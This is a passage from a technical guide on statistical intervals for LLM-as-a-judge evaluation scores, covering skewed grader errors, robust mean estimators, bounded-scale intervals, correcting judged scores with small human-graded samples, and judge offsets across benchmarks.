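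Symmetry alone gives a weaker guarantee. If every sample of 100 contained exactly four six-point errors, each equally likely to be up or down, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so coverage would be 87.5%. Székely's calculations suggest that in large samples a multiplier of √5, or about 2.24, is enough for any symmetric errors.

The t interval also held up in a recent test on 2,400 numerical integration tasks. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) describes the test and traces the interval's robustness back to work by Bradley Efron in 1969. Estimates in numerical integration tend to be nearly symmetric with very heavy tails. An interval failed a task if it contained the true value in fewer than 927 of 1,000 repetitions. The t interval failed three tasks, and the simplest bootstrap interval failed 1,698.

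The number of independent observations can be much smaller than the number of grades. RealMath-Eval has 224 student answers but only 14 problems, and a judge that misreads one problem may make the same error on all 16 answers to it. Allowing for this in effect means averaging 14 values. Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, warns that even moderately heavy tails can make the t test unreliable when there are few groups, and that unequal group sizes themselves create a kind of heavy tail. In the simulations of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the usual correction for grouped questions also had poor coverage on small benchmarks, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage.

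### Skewed errors

Suppose instead that the judge is exactly right on 96% of answers and six points too high on the other 4%. The true average error is then +0.24. A sample of 100 contains none of the large errors 1.7% of the time and exactly one 7.0% of the time. The interval is the single point 0 with none and runs from −0.06 to 0.18 with one, so it falls below +0.24 in both cases. Samples with ten or more large errors give intervals entirely above +0.24, but only 0.7% of samples have that many. The overall coverage is 90.6%, and Hall's approximation gives 89.9%.

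Nearly all the intervals that miss the true average lie below it, which makes the judge look less lenient than it is. Samples with few large errors have a low average and a small standard error, so the interval is narrowest when the average is furthest below the truth. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) describes the general pattern, in which the t statistic (the sample average minus the true average, divided by the standard error) is skewed in the opposite direction from the sample average, and twice as strongly.

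The number of answers needed therefore depends mainly on skewness. Owen quotes a rule by Boos and Hughes-Oliver, based on simulations, that for skewness γ the 95% t interval has at least 94% coverage when n is at least (5.66γ)². With this judge's skewness of 4.7, that means about 700 answers. The common rule of thumb that 30 observations are enough works only for skewness up to about 1. Getting the error rate right on each side separately takes far more data. Owen cites a calculation that an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2, needs at least 4,815 observations to bring the error rate on each side within 0.25 percentage points of the intended 2.5%.

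Skewed errors affect the average judged grade on a benchmark much less than the average error in a calibration sample. If the errors are unrelated to the reference grades and have a standard deviation of 1.2, and the judged grades have a standard deviation of 2, the errors contribute (1.2/2)³ = 0.22 times their own skewness to the skewness of the grades. An error skewness of 4.7 then contributes about 1, which lowers coverage by a quarter of a percentage point with 100 answers. This is a simplification, because a judge can give six points too many only to a very poor answer, so the errors do depend on the reference grades. But it explains why skewed errors matter most when the analyst averages the errors, usually from a small sample.

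The bootstrap t interval is one remedy for skewness. The analyst computes each bootstrap sample's t statistic around the original average, then replaces the usual multipliers with the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these statistics. With ten observations from an exponential distribution, Owen found that this method raised coverage from 90.0% to 94.2% and made the interval 40% longer on average.

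The method can break down when many errors are exactly zero. If 19 of 20 errors are zero, 36% of the resamples leave out the nonzero one and have a standard deviation of zero. Their t statistic is infinite, and so is the interval. Owen proposes giving every observation a random positive weight instead of leaving some out, which keeps the interval finite. In the exponential example, this version had 93.1% coverage, and its interval was 14% longer than the t interval.

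### The centre of a Student-t fit

An analyst who fits a Student-t distribution to grader errors by maximum likelihood could report a confidence interval for its centre μ instead of one for the ordinary average. When the errors follow that distribution, the interval for μ is narrower, contrary to what the common claim about Student-t models suggests.

The Fisher information that a single error gives about the centre is (ν + 1)/((ν + 3)σ²). With ν = 5 and a scale of 1, this is 3/4, the value that *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) uses. In large samples the variance of the fitted centre is the inverse of the total information, so

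variance of the fitted centre ≈ σ²(ν + 3)/((ν + 1)n),

variance of the sample average = σ²ν/((ν − 2)n).

At ν = 3 these are 1.5σ²/n and 3σ²/n. The fitted centre is as precise as an ordinary average of twice as many errors.

| ν | Variance of the centre relative to the average | Width of the interval relative to the usual one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
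| 10 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The gain comes from giving large errors little weight, which is harmless only if upward and downward errors balance. If they do not, the fitted centre no longer estimates the average error. The ten errors from the previous section average 1.7, but a Student-t with ν = 3 fitted to them has its centre at −0.05, because it gives very little weight to the largest error, 20.

A Student-t fit can misestimate the average error however much data it uses. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100, 95% of a judge's errors follow a Gaussian centred on zero and 5% follow one centred on +20, both with a standard deviation of 3. The average error is +1, but a Student-t with ν = 3 fitted to an unlimited number of these errors is centred at about 0.1. With 400 errors, a typical interval for the ordinary average runs from 0.5 to 1.5. A typical Student-t interval runs from −0.2 to 0.4, which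 is narrower but excludes the true average.

The judge shifts the score by its average error, including the rare large errors. The fitted centre describes the judge's error on a typical answer, and it equals the average only if the errors are symmetric. Real judges are often lenient, and a small sample cannot show that their errors are symmetric, so the ordinary average is the safer choice.

### No interval works for every distribution

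The t interval fails for some skewed distributions, and any replacement fails for others unless the analyst assumes something about the distribution. Raghu Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that, for any method that always produces a finite interval from n observations, there are distributions with finite variance for which the coverage is arbitrarily close to zero.

The reason, as with the earlier limit on estimating a mean, is that a sample can miss a rare value. Suppose a judge makes an error of a million points once in 10,000 answers, on a scale without limits, and is otherwise exactly right. Its average error is 100 points, but a sample of 100 answers has a 99% chance of containing only zero errors. A method with 95% coverage for this judge must therefore include 100 in its interval whenever all the sampled errors are zero. The same argument works for any error larger than a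 million, so no finite upper limit is enough.

This does not contradict the central limit theorem, because the t interval can require arbitrarily many observations. The data may not show that there are too few.

Hammouda and colleagues measure how serious this problem is for a given distribution and sample size. Let ξ be an error minus the true average, divided by the true standard deviation, and let δ be the permitted chance of missing, 0.05 for a 95% interval. They define α as the largest number γ for which values with

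ξ² ≤ nγ/ln(1/δ)

contribute at least a share γ of the variance. They call nα the effective sample size. It is close to n if moderate errors account for most of the variance, and much smaller if rare, very large errors do.

In the earlier example, where 95% of errors have a standard deviation of 3 points and 5% have a standard deviation of 20, this definition gives an effective sample size of about 5 for 20 errors, 45 for 100 and 160 for 200. With Gaussian errors, a sample of 20 has an effective size of about 18. These figures are rough because the theory doesn't specify constant factors, but the effective size rises quickly as a share of the actual size once a sample reliably includes some of the rare errors.

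The main theorem states that the shortest interval with guaranteed coverage has a length proportional to σ√(ln(1/δ)/(nα)). The analyst has to supply a lower limit for α, because no method can learn it from the data. Given that limit, the interval takes three steps:

- Split the sample into blocks, average each block, and take the median of these averages as the estimate of the mean.
- In each block, average the squared distances from that estimate. The median of these figures is a robust estimate of the variance, σ̂².
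- Use 5σ̂√(ln(1/δ)/(nα)) as the half-width of the interval.

With α = 0.25 and 95% confidence, the half-width is 17σ̂/√n. If σ̂ equals the ordinary standard deviation, this is almost nine times the usual half-width of 1.96 standard errors.

In their experiments, Hammouda and colleagues used a smaller constant, chosen so that the coverage was right in an easy case with α near 1. They kept it fixed and always supplied 0.25 as the limit for α. The test data were lopsided mixtures with a true α of 1, 0.25 or 0.1. As α fell, the Student-t interval began to miss too often, and so did an earlier robust method that relies on averages being roughly symmetric. The new interval kept its intended coverage throughout but was wider. With a true α of 0.1, however, the supplied limit was wrong, so the theorem did not guarantee this coverage. An analyst with a small calibration sample is in a similar position,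 because the data cannot confirm the limit.

### Median-of-means and Catoni's estimator

Robust estimates of the mean limit the influence of large values and, unlike the centre of a Student-t fit, have a guarantee that also covers skewed distributions. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (van Parys and Zwart, 2026) compares the main ones.

The first step above uses median-of-means. To keep the chance of error at 2.5% on each side, the standard theorem uses 30 blocks. For any distribution with finite variance, it then guarantees that the estimate is within 10.9σ/√n of the true mean, where σ is the true standard deviation.

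The guarantee is loose enough to allow a considerable bias. The lenient judge scores 4% of answers six points too high. When 100 of its errors are divided into blocks of three or four, most blocks contain no large error, so the median of the block averages is practically always zero, although the true average is 0.24. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the median is within about 1.3 points of the true average.

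Olivier Catoni's estimator (2012) is more precise. The ordinary average is the value θ at which the differences X − θ add up to zero. Catoni's estimator first passes each difference through a function that is nearly a straight line close to zero but grows only like a logarithm further out. One version, for a positive difference x and a tuning constant λ, is

ψ(x) = ln(1 + x/λ + x²/(2λ²)),

with the mirror image for negative differences. A large error still pulls the estimate towards it, but with much less force than in an ordinary average.

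With λ chosen for the sample size and confidence level, Catoni's estimate is within 2.7σ/√(n − 7.4) of the true mean with at least 95% probability. For a large sample, the resulting interval is about 40% wider than the Gaussian approximation, a modest increase given that the guarantee covers every distribution with that variance. As the required confidence approaches 100%, no method can improve on the leading constant in Catoni's guarantee, because it matches the best possible constant for Gaussian data.

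| Method | 95% half-width in large samples | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1.96σ/√n | That n is large enough for the Gaussian approximation |
| Catoni's estimator | 2.7σ/√n | An upper limit for σ |
| Median-of-means | 10.9σ/√n | Nothing for the estimate, an upper limit for σ for the interval |

The need for σ is a serious obstacle. Catoni's estimator uses σ to choose λ, and both guarantees depend on its true value. If the analyst substitutes the sample standard deviation, a sample without large errors gives too narrow an interval, as with the t interval. Bahadur and Savage's theorem shows that no general method avoids this problem. Robust means are therefore most useful when the variance has a bound known from outside the sample, such as the one a grading scale provides.

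### What a bounded grading scale adds

On a 0–7 scale, an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers can change the average by at most 0.0007 points. The million-point error in the proof is impossible on such a scale, so finite intervals with guaranteed coverage exist.

*On the T-test* (Novak, 2020) shows that the Gaussian or Student approximation behind the t interval can fail even when every distribution under consideration is bounded. For example, if a judge is exactly right on 99% of answers and six points too high on the rest, 37% of samples of 100 answers contain no errors. For those samples, the t interval has zero width and misses the true average error of 0.06 points.

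However, the scoring scale limits how much such errors can change the average. If a check of 100 randomly chosen answers finds no grading errors, the analyst can be 95% confident that the judge errs on less than 3% of answers. Even if each error raised a score by seven points, the average would rise by no more than 0.21 points.

Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval for samples of any kind. If all values lie in a range of width R, the 95% interval is

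average ± R × √(ln(40)/(2n)), or about ±1.36R/√n.

This interval holds for every sample size and every distribution within the range. But its width doesn't depend on the observed spread, so it is just as wide for a judge that is almost always right as for one that guesses.

Empirical Bernstein intervals use the sample standard deviation s and add a term for large values that the sample may have missed. In the version by Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil, the 95% half-width is

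s × √(2 ln(80)/n) + 7R ln(80)/(3(n − 1)).

The second term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the first, so it matters mainly in small samples. The table shows the half-widths for grades on a 0–7 scale with a standard deviation of 2.

| Number of answers | t interval | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

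The range of grader errors is twice as wide, from −7 to +7, so the Hoeffding interval is also twice as wide. With 100 errors, it extends 1.9 points on either side of the average, which is too wide to be very useful for correcting a score.

Betting intervals, which Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas developed in a 2024 paper, are usually narrower. To test whether the true average could be m, the analyst imagines a gambler who starts with a capital of 1. After each score X, the capital is multiplied by

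1 + λ(X − m),

where the gambler chooses λ before seeing X and keeps it small enough that the capital cannot become negative. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The 95% interval consists of all values of m for which it stays below 20. Because λ can depend on earlier scores, the bets adapt to their spread.

For the model that passes all 20 questions, suppose the gambler puts half the capital on passes and half on failures, staking each half in full every time. If m is 0.8, each pass multiplies the half on passes by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so after 20 passes it has grown from 0.5 to 43. That rules out 0.8, and the same calculation rules out every accuracy below 83%. Hoeffding's lower limit is 70%, and the Wilson interval's is 84%. Staking everything works well here only because the model never fails. One failure would reduce the half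 on passes to zero, so practical versions use smaller stakes and give wider intervals for a perfect score.

Owen notes that all these guaranteed intervals are much wider than those based on the central limit theorem. For the average judged grade on a benchmark with many hundreds of independent questions and only moderate skewness, the t interval is accurate enough, and the extra width of a guaranteed interval brings little benefit. The guaranteed intervals are worth using for small samples of skewed errors, where a 95% t interval can miss the true average far more than 5% of the time.

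## Correcting a judged score with a small human-graded sample

An analyst can estimate the judge's average error from a human-graded sample and subtract it from the score. These samples are usually small, so rare large errors affect the estimate more than they would affect an average over a whole benchmark.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

The correction has four steps:

- Average the judge's grades over all N answers on the benchmark.
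- Ask experts to grade a random sample of n answers, and average the grader errors in that sample.
- Subtract the second average from the first.
- Add the variances of the two averages to get the variance of the result.

The 95% confidence interval is then

corrected score ± 1.96 × √(variance of the grader errors/n + variance of the judge's grades/N).

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced this method for any quantity that a machine-learning system can predict easily but people can measure only with much effort. They note that survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the difference estimator. The method works even with an inaccurate judge, which only makes the interval wider. The formula assumes that the calibration answers are separate from the other N, but an overlap makes little difference when n is much smaller than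 N.

Suppose a judge has graded 2,000 answers on the 0–7 scale, with an average of 3.28 and a standard deviation of 3. Experts regrade 50 of them and find two errors, each a 7 for an answer that deserved 0. The average error in the sample is 0.28, so the corrected score is 3.00. The variance is 1.92/50 = 0.038 for the average error and 9/2,000 = 0.0045 for the judge's average, which together give a 95% interval of ±0.41. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the 50 expert grades, so having the judge grade more answers would hardly narrow the interval. Averaging the 50 expert grades without using the judge would give about ±0.8.

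*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) describes a tuned version that multiplies the judge's grades by a weight λ wherever they appear. Setting λ = 1 gives the correction above, and λ = 0 gives the average of the human grades alone. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and a well-chosen λ makes its variance no larger than that of the human average. In the simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), where judges were right on 60% to 80% of answers, tuning typically made the intervals 35–55% narrower.

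### Rare large errors in a sample of 50

Suppose the judge in this example scores 96% of all answers correctly and gives 7 instead of 0 on the other 4%. Its true average error is 0.04 × 7 = 0.28 points. The table shows what an analyst would conclude about that average from 50 randomly chosen answers.

| Seven-point errors found | Chance | Usual 95% interval | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
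| 0 | 13% | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 1 | 27% | −0.13 to 0.41 | 0.00 to 0.75 |
| 2 | 28% | −0.10 to 0.66 | 0.03 to 0.96 |
| 3 | 18% | −0.05 to 0.89 | 0.09 to 1.16 |

The usual interval contains 0.28 in about 87% of samples, and nearly all the misses are samples with no large errors. In those cases the analyst leaves the score at 3.28 and reports an interval of ±0.13, which reflects only the spread of the judge's grades. The true score of 3.00 is well outside that interval.

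The exact interval multiplies the binomial limits for the rate of large errors by seven points. When none of the 50 answers has a large error, that rate could still be as high as 7.1%, which allows an average error of up to 0.5 points. This interval contains the true average in 98.6% of samples, but it assumes that every error is seven points too high. If errors can go either way, a sample with no large errors is compatible with an average error anywhere from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

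As in the previous section, a Student-t distribution centred on the bulk of the errors gives an average error of zero, so it leaves the full 0.28-point bias in the score.

Auditors have worked on the same problem since the late 1950s. A company's recorded amounts correspond to the judge's grades, and the amounts an auditor verifies to the reference grades. Most records contain no error. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* (National Academies Press) reproduces simulations by Frost and Tamura (1987) in which the overstatements vary in size. With 4% of records overstated and 50 records checked, the true error was above the upper end of the usual 95% interval 32% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. The rate fell to 14% with 200 records checked and 7% with 800. These rates are higher than in the example above because a sample can include a few small errors and still miss the large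 ones.

Kenneth Stringer, an accountant, presented a widely used remedy in 1963. Berger, Chiodini and Zenga (2020), in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, give the formula. Let u₀, u₁ and u₂ be the upper limits for the error rate after zero, one and two errors in the sample. Stringer's limit counts u₀ as if every unseen error had the largest possible size. It then adds u₁ − u₀ times the size of the largest observed error, u₂ − u₁ times the size of the next, and so on, with sizes as fractions of the maximum. For 50 answers with one error of seven points and one of two points, the 95% upper limit for the average error is

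7 × (0.058 + 0.033 × 7/7 + 0.029 × 2/7) = 0.70 points.

The usual method gives 0.42. In simulations, Stringer's limit has consistently had at least the intended coverage, but Berger and colleagues note that it is usually much larger than the true error. According to National Academies Press, nobody has satisfactorily explained why the formula takes this form.

The bounded-score intervals of the previous section also protect against unseen errors, but Hoeffding's interval for 50 grader errors would be ±2.7 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to combine any valid interval for the average error with one for the judge's average grade, by splitting the permitted 5% chance of missing the true value between the two intervals. For a clean sample of 50, an exact 96% interval for the average error is ±0.53 points, and the 99% interval for the judge's average grade is ±0.17. Together they put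 the true score between 2.6 and 4.0, a wide range but one that includes 3.00.

### Choosing which answers to check

A purely random sample uses many checks on answers whose grades cannot be much too high. Auditors often make the chance of checking a record proportional to its recorded amount, because a large amount can be overstated by more than a small one. Similarly, a grade can be too high by at most its own value, which is seven points for a grade of 7 and zero for a grade of 0.

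Suppose the judge gave a 7 to 600 of the 2,000 answers, and that all 80 large errors are among them. If the analyst draws 40 of the 50 checks from these 600, the chance of finding no large error falls from 13% to 0.3%. The analyst must then weight the two groups by their true sizes:

average error = 0.3 × average error among the 7s + 0.7 × average error among the rest.

Without these weights, the estimate would average about 0.75 instead of 0.28. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.11, down from 0.19, and the coverage of the usual interval rises from 87% to about 90%. But only ten checks remain for the other 1,400 answers. Even if those checks find no errors, the error rate among the 1,400 could still be as high as 31%, so this design makes sense only if other evidence shows that the judge rarely gives grades that are much too low.

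More generally, the analyst can give each answer its own chance of being checked and divide each error found by that chance. The result is unbiased if every chance is known and above zero.

Targeting the answers a model is uncertain about is riskier. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested three methods of this kind in *Pro-Active Inference*, using 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With 2.5% of the transactions checked, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform sampling. The model had given 39 of the frauds a probability of fraud below 1%, so the methods seldom checked them, even though each method spread half of its sampling probability evenly. On seven other data sets, where the outcomes were less rare, coverage was close to 95%. A judge may similarly make its worst errors in grades it gives with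 confidence.

Answers to the same problem should not count as independent checks. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulates a similar case with video frames from the same broadcasts. Intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of repetitions. Adjusted intervals usually contained it in 93% to 95%, but in only 88% when few broadcasts had labels. For a benchmark, checking one answer on each of 50 problems is therefore usually more informative than checking ten answers on each of five.

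The analyst also needs to develop the judge without using the calibration answers. In the simulations of *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), fitting the predictor on the same labels used for the correction reduced coverage to about 58% when a tenth of the data had labels. Fitting on one part of the labels and correcting with another largely solved the problem. Rewriting a judge's instructions until its grades match the calibration sample carries the same risk, because the judge's errors then look smaller on that sample than on the rest of the benchmark.

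Stopping the expert grading as soon as the interval looks decisive also reduces coverage. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recomputed ordinary 95% intervals after each of 3,000 cases in 200 simulated evaluations. Every interval contained the true value in only 53.5% of the evaluations. A method similar to the previous section's betting intervals raised this to 99.5%, but its intervals were wider.

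### Pass/fail grades and the judge's two error rates

For pass/fail grades there is another correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge's expected pass rate is

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀),

and solving for θ gives

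θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 will, on average, give a score of 42% to a model that is right 20% of the time and 87% to one that is right 95% of the time. It overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above 75%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. If the calibration sample has m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

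[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of its centre. Before calculating the interval, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the benchmark's count, so a calibration sample without errors does not produce a variance of zero. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly.

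They tested the method on simulated benchmarks of 1,000 answers with 200 calibration answers, using the judge just described and 21 true pass rates from 0% to 100%. Over 10,000 repetitions for each rate, the corrected interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate. The uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except at a few rates.

Correct coverage does not make the interval narrow. For a true pass rate of 50% in this set-up, the formulas give these half-widths:

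| Method | 95% half-width, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 200 human grades alone | 6.9 |
| Subtracting the judge's average error | 6.8 |
| Subtracting with a tuned λ | 5.7 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 10.3 |

The last method is worse here than using human grades alone. Lee and colleagues work out when it is better. With unlimited judged answers and equal sensitivity and specificity, both must be above about 85%, even at a 50% pass rate, the most favourable case. If both are 90%, the method beats human grades alone for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier task. The method's intervals on Chatbot Arena had 95% to 99% coverage but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

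The balance of the calibration sample also affects the width. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, and then choosing the rest so that

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)).

For the judge above and a judged pass rate of 42%, this means a sample of 200 with about 141 incorrect and 59 correct answers. The analyst can choose answers this way only from a pool of answers whose correct grades are already known.

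The same method works for more than two grades if the analyst replaces the two error rates with a table of how often each true grade receives each judged grade. In a simulation with six grades, the judge gave the fourth grade to an average of 312 of 1,000 items, when 250 deserved it. The correction reduced this average to 265 but made the estimate much less stable. On a 0–7 scale in whole points, the analyst has to estimate 56 separate probabilities to fill the table, but only the average error to use subtraction.

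Limits on the judge's error rates can stabilise the estimated score. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the human grades to calculate a 75% range for each error rate. They then find the score and the error rates, within those ranges, that make all the human and judge grades most probable. This adds some bias but reduces variance. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when they estimated separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence.

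These limits come from the same small sample, so they add no information about errors that the sample missed. Evidence from elsewhere can provide that information. Suppose 1,000 earlier checks show that the judge gives 7 instead of 0 on at most 5% of answers. If the judge is no worse on the new answers, this error raises the average score by at most 0.35 points, even when the new sample of 50 contains no such errors.

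### Using one model's correction for another model

Reusing a calibration sample for every model on a leaderboard saves a lot of expert time, but a judge's average error depends on whose answers it grades. In the 0–7 example, suppose 40% of the first model's answers deserve 0 and the judge wrongly gives a 7 to one in ten of them, for an average error of 0.28 points. If only 10% of a stronger model's answers deserve 0 and the judge misgrades them at the same rate, its average error for that model is 0.07 points. Subtracting 0.28 would make the stronger model's score 0.21 points too low.

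The sensitivity and specificity correction avoids this problem because it allows the share of correct answers to change. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations in which 25% to 75% of calibration answers and 50% of test answers were correct. Subtraction gave biased scores whenever the two shares differed. But their correction assumes that the judge's two error rates stay the same, and these may change if a stronger model's wrong answers are more convincing.

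Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Mistral Large was the judge. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B minus that of Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
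| Sensitivity and specificity, shared between models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned subtraction, separate for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. This error was larger than the error without correction. The tuned subtraction correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, and the interval narrowly missed the true value.

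Fiedler explains the failure with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. In biology, it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so it magnifies any mismatch between models. If J is 0.2, a mismatch of three percentage points in the judged pass rate becomes an error of 15 points. The tuned subtraction is more stable because a low J also lowers the best λ, so the estimate relies mostly on the human grades.

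Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a reason not to use the same correction for both models, but a shared correction can still mislead when no clear difference appears. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were almost tied.

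Differences in the answers can cause such mismatches even if the judge is not told which model it is grading. Ameur and colleagues, who studied agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web tasks with expert verdicts. In that analysis, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of attempts but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. An agent that tends to succeed after many steps would therefore get too low a score, although the analysis does not show that length itself causes the drop.

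Ameur and colleagues derive the resulting bias. If the calibration sample gives a sensitivity s₀ and a specificity t₀, but the values for the new agent are s and t, the corrected score is wrong by

[θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1).

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on the first agent's calibration answers, but its sensitivity for the new agent is only 0.7, with specificity unchanged. If the new agent's true success rate is 50%, its corrected score is 33%. More calibration answers from the first agent would not reduce this error. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict can make the error larger or smaller.

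In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, the shared correction had a bias of up to 24.5 percentage points, even though Ameur and colleagues gave it the exact error rates for the calibration data. Its 95% intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Random human checks of each agent's own attempts reduced the largest bias to below 0.3 points, and the intervals then contained the true rate about 94% of the time.

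An alternative is to estimate separate error rates for different kinds of attempt, but this needs many more labels. With 48 combinations of length, task and tool use, the average error was 18.8 points using 600 calibration labels and still 7.7 points using 4,800. Randomly checking 12% of the new attempts instead gave an average error of about two points.

If the analyst cannot obtain human grades for some kinds of attempt, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range for the success rate, from its value if all those attempts failed to its value if they all succeeded. In one of their examples, the calibration data did not cover 20% of an agent's attempts, and the range ran from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short attempts to long ones gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below the range.

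## Errors shared across a whole benchmark

An analyst can use human grades to estimate a judge's shared offset and subtract it, but many benchmarks have no human grades. In that case, the analyst can only use how much judges differ in general to estimate how large the offset might be. The sample size for that estimate is the number of independent judges, regardless of how many answers each has graded.

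Suppose J judges each grade the same n answers, and the score is the average of all their grades. If the judges' offsets are independent with variance τ², and the averaged grades vary from answer to answer with variance σ², the variance of the score is

τ²/J + σ²/n.

Grading more answers shrinks only the second term. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the grades have a standard deviation of 30 points and the judges' offsets have a standard deviation of 2.24 points. With one judge, the standard error is 3.7 points for 100 answers and 2.3 for 10,000, and it stays above 2.24 however many answers are graded. With five judges and 10,000 answers, the standard error is 1.0 points.

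Rubrics and laboratories add error in the same way as judges, each through its own term. If the five judges all use one rubric, and rubric offsets have a standard deviation of 2 points, the judge and rubric offsets together contribute √(5/5 + 4/1) = 2.2 points to the standard error. Adding fifteen judges would reduce this only to 2.1, while adding a second, independently written rubric would reduce it to 1.7.

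### Five judges

Suppose five judges had average errors of −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3 points on an earlier benchmark with plenty of reference grades. The mean of these offsets is 0 and their squares add up to 20, so the sample variance is 20/4 = 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24 points. The standard error of the average offset is √(5/5) = 1 point.

With the Gaussian multiplier, the 95% interval for the average offset of judges of this kind is ±1.96 points. But the analyst estimated the standard deviation from only five numbers, so the correct multiplier is 2.78, from Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom, and the interval widens to ±2.78 points.

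An analyst who plans to use a sixth judge on a benchmark without reference grades needs a range for that judge's offset. A Gaussian fit that treats the average and standard deviation as exact gives ±1.96 × 2.24 = ±4.4 points. Uncertainty about the average raises the variance from 5 to 5 + 5/5 = 6, and uncertainty about the standard deviation raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.78. Together they widen the range to ±2.78 × √6 = ±6.8 points.

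| 95% range for | Multiplier 1.96 | Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| The average offset of such judges | ±1.96 | ±2.78 |
| The offset of one new judge | ±4.4 | ±6.8 |

If the offsets are Gaussian, the intervals in the right-hand column have 95% coverage. The method that gives ±1.96 has 88% coverage, and the one that gives ±4.4 has 85%. The Gaussian range is therefore too narrow here, as is commonly claimed, but the cause is the small number of judges rather than heavy tails.

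Five offsets are too few to show whether the tails are heavy, so the choice of ν has to rest on other evidence. Their kurtosis is 2.05, so a Gaussian fits them better than any Student-t. But with the centre at 0, a Student-t with ν = 3 still has 68% of the Gaussian's likelihood, and one with ν = 1 has 34%. Both are well above the 15% cut-off used earlier for plausible values of ν. The choice matters because the range for a new judge, taking the fitted scale as exact, is ±5.3 points at ν = 3 and ±15.7 at ν = 1.

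### 41,000 scientific measurements

Different laboratories have long measured the same quantities. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2018) collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each with at least five independent measurements and clearly stated uncertainties. The medical results came from Cochrane reviews and the physics results from standard reference tables. The data also included interlaboratory studies, in which many laboratories measured the same sample or standard without knowing the expected answer or one another's results.

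Bailey converted every stated uncertainty u to the equivalent of one standard deviation and compared all possible pairs of measurements of each quantity:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²).

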